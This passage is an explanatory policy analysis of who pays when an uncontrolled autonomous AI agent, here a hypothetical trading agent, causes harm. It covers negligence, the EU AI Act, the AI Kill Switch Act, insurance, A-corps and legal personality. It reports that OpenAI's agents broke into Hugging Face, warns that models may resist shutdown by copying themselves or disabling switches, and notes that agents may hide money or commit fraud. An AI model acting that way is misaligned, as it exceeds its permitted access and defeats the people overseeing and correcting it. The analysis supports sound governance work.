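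The list of layers covers suppliers of things such as cables and processors, but leaves out the person who launched the agent. The trading agent's user chose to give it money, an audience and sole control of its key, and the suppliers' excuses do not apply to that decision.

### The four "invalidities"

*Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?* (Hu, Rong and Tay, 2025) describes four "invalidities", or reasons why ordinary law falls short for decentralised agents. Each is a real obstacle, but a court that can find the user still has options.

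| Invalidity | The claim | What a court could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial | The agent works across borders, so no country's law fully applies | Act against a user or money within its own territory |
| Technical | The agent's design resists outside control | Ask why the user chose that design |
| Enforcement | Punishing the people who launched the agent may not stop it | Make them pay, and discourage others |
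| Accountability | The agent is not a legal person | Hold a person responsible, as with a dangerous animal or machine |

Under the law of negligence, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, so the user's choice of design matters. Suppose a stop signal would have cost the user 1,000 dollars and lowered the chance of an 80,000-dollar loss from 5% to 1%. The average loss would have fallen by 0.04 × 80,000 = 3,200 dollars, more than three times the cost of the signal. A court might well decide that a careful person would have paid for it. The user's inability to stop the agent would then support the followers' claim instead of excusing the user.

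The followers could still lose, because a stop signal might not have helped if the tip did all its damage within five minutes. It may also be hard to show that the user was unusually careless. Pearson points out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that thousands of people have set up OpenClaw agents in much the same way. If one of those agents causes a disaster, its owner may have been as careful as the others and simply had bad luck.

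### Who answers under existing law

Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, tests five parts of the law against AI agents. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes her summary. The five are agency law (which covers people who act on another's behalf), product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. She applies them to three situations:

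1. One firm builds the agent and puts it into use.
2. Different parties build and use the agent, but both are known.
3. Nobody can identify either party.

All five fail in the third situation because there is no one to hold responsible. The trading agent belongs there only if its user is anonymous. If investigators can find the user, the agent does not belong there merely because the user cannot control it.

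Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that agency law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people without treating the system as a person. A court could ask whether the trading agent was doing the job its user had given it when it posted the tip. The user might reply that the agent was not acting on their behalf because it no longer followed their instructions. This reply is weaker if the user still expects to receive the profits.

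Product liability covers harm from defective products, so applying it requires identifying who made the product. One company published the model, volunteers may have written the framework around it, and the user combined the two and left out the stop signal. If the missing signal is the defect, the user looks most like the manufacturer. A company that published a general-purpose model could fairly say it never designed a trading agent.

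The EU AI Act places most duties on providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. At launch, the trading agent's user was arguably both. Afterwards, it is hard to call them a deployer because they no longer direct the agent. They may still be its provider, but they could not carry out any duty that requires access to the running system, such as human oversight where Article 14 applies.

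The company that published the model may also be a provider, but only of the model, not of the trading agent. Hu and Rong note that the act's exemptions for open-source models assume an identifiable provider and do not mention pseudonymous developers or self-supporting agents. The act therefore offers little help if a pseudonymous developer modifies an open-weight model and an anonymous user launches it.

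### The AI Kill Switch Act

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the makers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to switch them off. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

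The sponsor's text, dated ten days earlier, would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing power to develop.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least 500 million dollars from the system in the previous calendar year.

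The Secretary of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the ability to stop running the model, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. The companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

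After such an incident, the Secretary could order the company to use its switch. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring the order could cost it up to 20 million dollars a day, and other violations up to 2 million.

The act would have applied to the July incident, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own machines. It would also matter if the trading agent used a closed model from one of these companies, because the company could suspend the agent's account. But it would not cover an agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model on a stranger's machine. The developer's switch controls only the developer's service, and the trading agent's user earns far too little for the act to apply. The act also exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

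The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers make their models' parameters available. A later version could therefore cover more publishers of open-weight models, but it would not help them recall copies. If the law required them to be able to stop every copy, they could comply only by not publishing the parameters.

A closed model could also leave its developer's machines. Semafor warns that capable models may resist being switched off by copying themselves across the internet or disabling the switch. A company would need to use its switch before the model copied itself, but the act's emergency orders come only after an incident. The act's drafters could reply that a tested switch and a team ready to use it would make an escape less likely.

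### Four proposed remedies

Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make sure somebody pays for the harm caused by an agent that no one controls. The proposals differ in who pays and in what happens when that party has too little money.

| Remedy | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The person who launched the agent | Victims need not prove carelessness | That person may be poor or anonymous |
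| Compulsory insurance | An insurer | Victims can recover more than the user owns | Somebody has to check that the agent is insured |
| A registered company | The company, from its own assets | Victims have a named party to sue | The company may own very little |
| Legal personality for the agent | The agent, from its own assets | It could work without a human owner | The agent may hide its money or not care about losing it |

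#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the trading agent's user would have to compensate the followers however careful the user had been. This largely avoids Matthias's responsibility gap, because the followers would not have to show that the user intended or foresaw the false tip. It also gives the user a reason to consider every way the agent might cause harm, including ways a court might not think of.

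The threat of liability is limited to what the user can lose. Pearson cites the economist Steven Shavell, who called this the "judgment-proof problem". If the user owns 20,000 dollars, the stop signal from the earlier example lowers their average loss by only 0.04 × 20,000 = 800 dollars. The signal costs 1,000 dollars, so a user who cares only about money would leave it out. If victims could identify the user only half the time, the saving would fall to 400 dollars.

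Strict liability can also be too broad. If it applied to everyone who helped create an agent, a volunteer who fixed one bug in its framework could owe money for a fraud committed years later. Limiting it to the person who launched the agent would protect volunteers but give model publishers less reason to test for dangerous abilities.

#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could give a user with few assets a better reason to be careful. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium to cover the 80,000-dollar loss would be 4,000 dollars without the stop signal (5% of 80,000) and 800 dollars with it. The user would therefore save 3,200 dollars in premiums by spending 1,000 dollars on the stop signal. Followers could also recover their full losses even if the user owned only 20,000 dollars.

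The insurer would need to know whether the stop signal existed. Remote attestation could help by confirming that the agent runs a program the insurer has inspected. Cost is another obstacle, because even the lower premium equals 8% of the trading agent's 10,000 dollars in savings. Many hobby investors would therefore decide not to launch the agent, or launch it uninsured.

Rajagopalan proposes requirements for AI agents based on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. They are registration, identification, verification, records of the agent's life, proof of financial responsibility and a way to suspend the agent's activity. Her proposal therefore covers both paying for harm and stopping the agent, while insurance alone would cover only the payment.

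#### A registered company with assets

The trading agent could also operate through a company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. They explain how it would work in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026):

1. The owners register the company and disclose who they are.
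2. The government gives the company a secure digital key, which links the agents acting for it to its assets.
3. Anyone dealing with one of those agents uses the key to check which company it represents.
4. If the agent causes harm, the victims sue the company, and a court can take its money and computing power.

The proposal is meant to identify both the people behind an agent and the group of AI systems that acted together. A single task may involve dozens of copies, some of which exist for only seconds, so suing "the agent" could be meaningless, but the company lasts and can be sued instead. Arbel and his co-authors also expect whichever agent holds the key to supervise the others, because it could lose the resources it needs for its own goals if a helper is reckless.

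Hu and Rong accept that an A-corp would give victims somebody to sue, but object that punishing its owners would not stop an agent that runs on infrastructure they do not control. The owners might then take the blame for a system they could not change. This objection is strongest when the agent keeps money outside the company. If the company held all the agent's savings, a court could seize the money the agent needs to rent infrastructure. But a court order cannot move money that only the agent's private key controls, so registration would have to require the agent to keep its money in a smart contract that allows it to be frozen.

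An A-corp could also leave victims worse off than strict liability would. Under limited liability, a company's owners normally risk only what they put into it. If the trading agent's company owned 10,000 dollars, the followers could recover at most an eighth of their losses, even if its owner was rich. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, defends limited liability as a precondition for AI-run companies, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would use it to encourage people to register their agents, and let courts remove it as a backstop. Requiring a minimum level of capital or insurance would also help victims recover their losses.

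#### Legal personality for agents

Some proposals would let an agent own a company, or be a legal person itself, without any human owner. In May 2026 Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill for companies run by AI agents, in which human shareholders would be optional. Congress was still considering the bill in late August, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who also report that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July.

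The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the threat of punishment would not restrain an AI system, because nobody can imprison it. Milei replied in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that the greater the risk, the more victims need identifiable assets to claim against. He also thought Harari contradicted himself by saying that an AI system would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death to it. Milei expected such a system to be more cautious than a human executive.

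An agent that tries to avoid bankruptcy may take fewer risks, but it may also hide its money or commit fraud to stay solvent. According to Pearson, financial penalties can work only if the agent persists over time, values money, and has assets that courts can take. The first condition is doubtful because an agent is a program that may call different models at different times. A fine might therefore take money from an account without affecting the model that made the decision. Kolt (2026) also doubts that ordinary incentives and enforcement will work well on agents that decide very quickly and in ways people cannot interpret.

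Argentina's bill on AI-run companies requires more human involvement than its publicity suggests. Even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). Arbel and his co-authors think the bill is right to make the company pay for harm its agents cause, but criticise it for lacking the registries, keys and disclosure of owners that victims would need to find the right company.

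An AI agent may already be able to gain legal personality indirectly. LoPucki (2021), in *Algorithmic Entities*, credits the law professor Shawn Bayern with showing in 2014 that anyone could give an algorithm legal personality by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The trading agent could then sign contracts in the company's name, but the company might have no money.

Rajagopalan argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acts through people whom a court can question, punish or replace. An agent with only legal personality would have no such representative, and it might have no assets and be impossible to stop. Hadfield and her co-authors see a benefit in legal personality, because businesses may be more willing to deal with an agent they can sue for breaking a contract, but warn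 that people could use an agent to escape their own liability.

### Anonymous users and several countries

None of these remedies works well if nobody can find the user and the agent is not registered. Strict liability increases what the user owes without making them easier to find, and an anonymous user is unlikely to buy insurance or form a company. Pearson adds that some agents may have no responsible person left, because their owner has died or a long chain of agents created them.

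Hadfield and her co-authors describe an identifier that works like a car's licence plate. A registry would record the person or company behind the trading agent, while the agent's followers would see only a number. If the agent caused harm, the registry could reveal the name through a legal process. This would protect the user's privacy in ordinary trades, but it would help the followers only if the user had registered under a real name.

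Pearson quotes Rajagopalan as comparing an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality, which authorities may presume to be unlawful under the law of the sea. Every law-abiding supplier could refuse to serve such an agent, even if nobody knew who had launched it. This approach would depend on the duties governments place on suppliers, and Pearson admits that it would mostly catch agents inclined to obey the law anyway.

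Requiring a deposit before registration creates another problem, because an agent without an owner would have to earn the money while still unregistered. If suppliers refused all unregistered agents, it could register only by borrowing the deposit or earning it illegally.

Countries may also compete to attract agents by setting weaker requirements. According to The Next Web, Milei's government wants Argentina to be the first choice for AI businesses that want to avoid regulators. Suppose one country requires the trading agent's company to hold 80,000 dollars and another requires 1,000. The user would probably register the company in the second, even if most of the followers lived in the first. A court in the first country could still order the company to pay 80,000 dollars, but the company might have only 1,000 for the followers to collect.

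The followers' own country could refuse to recognise companies with so little capital, or require them to buy local insurance before seeking investors there. It could enforce either rule most easily against an agent that used local banks and advertised openly. If the agent was paid only in digital tokens, the followers would do better to look for the user's house or bank account, in whatever country it was, and ask a court there to enforce the debt.
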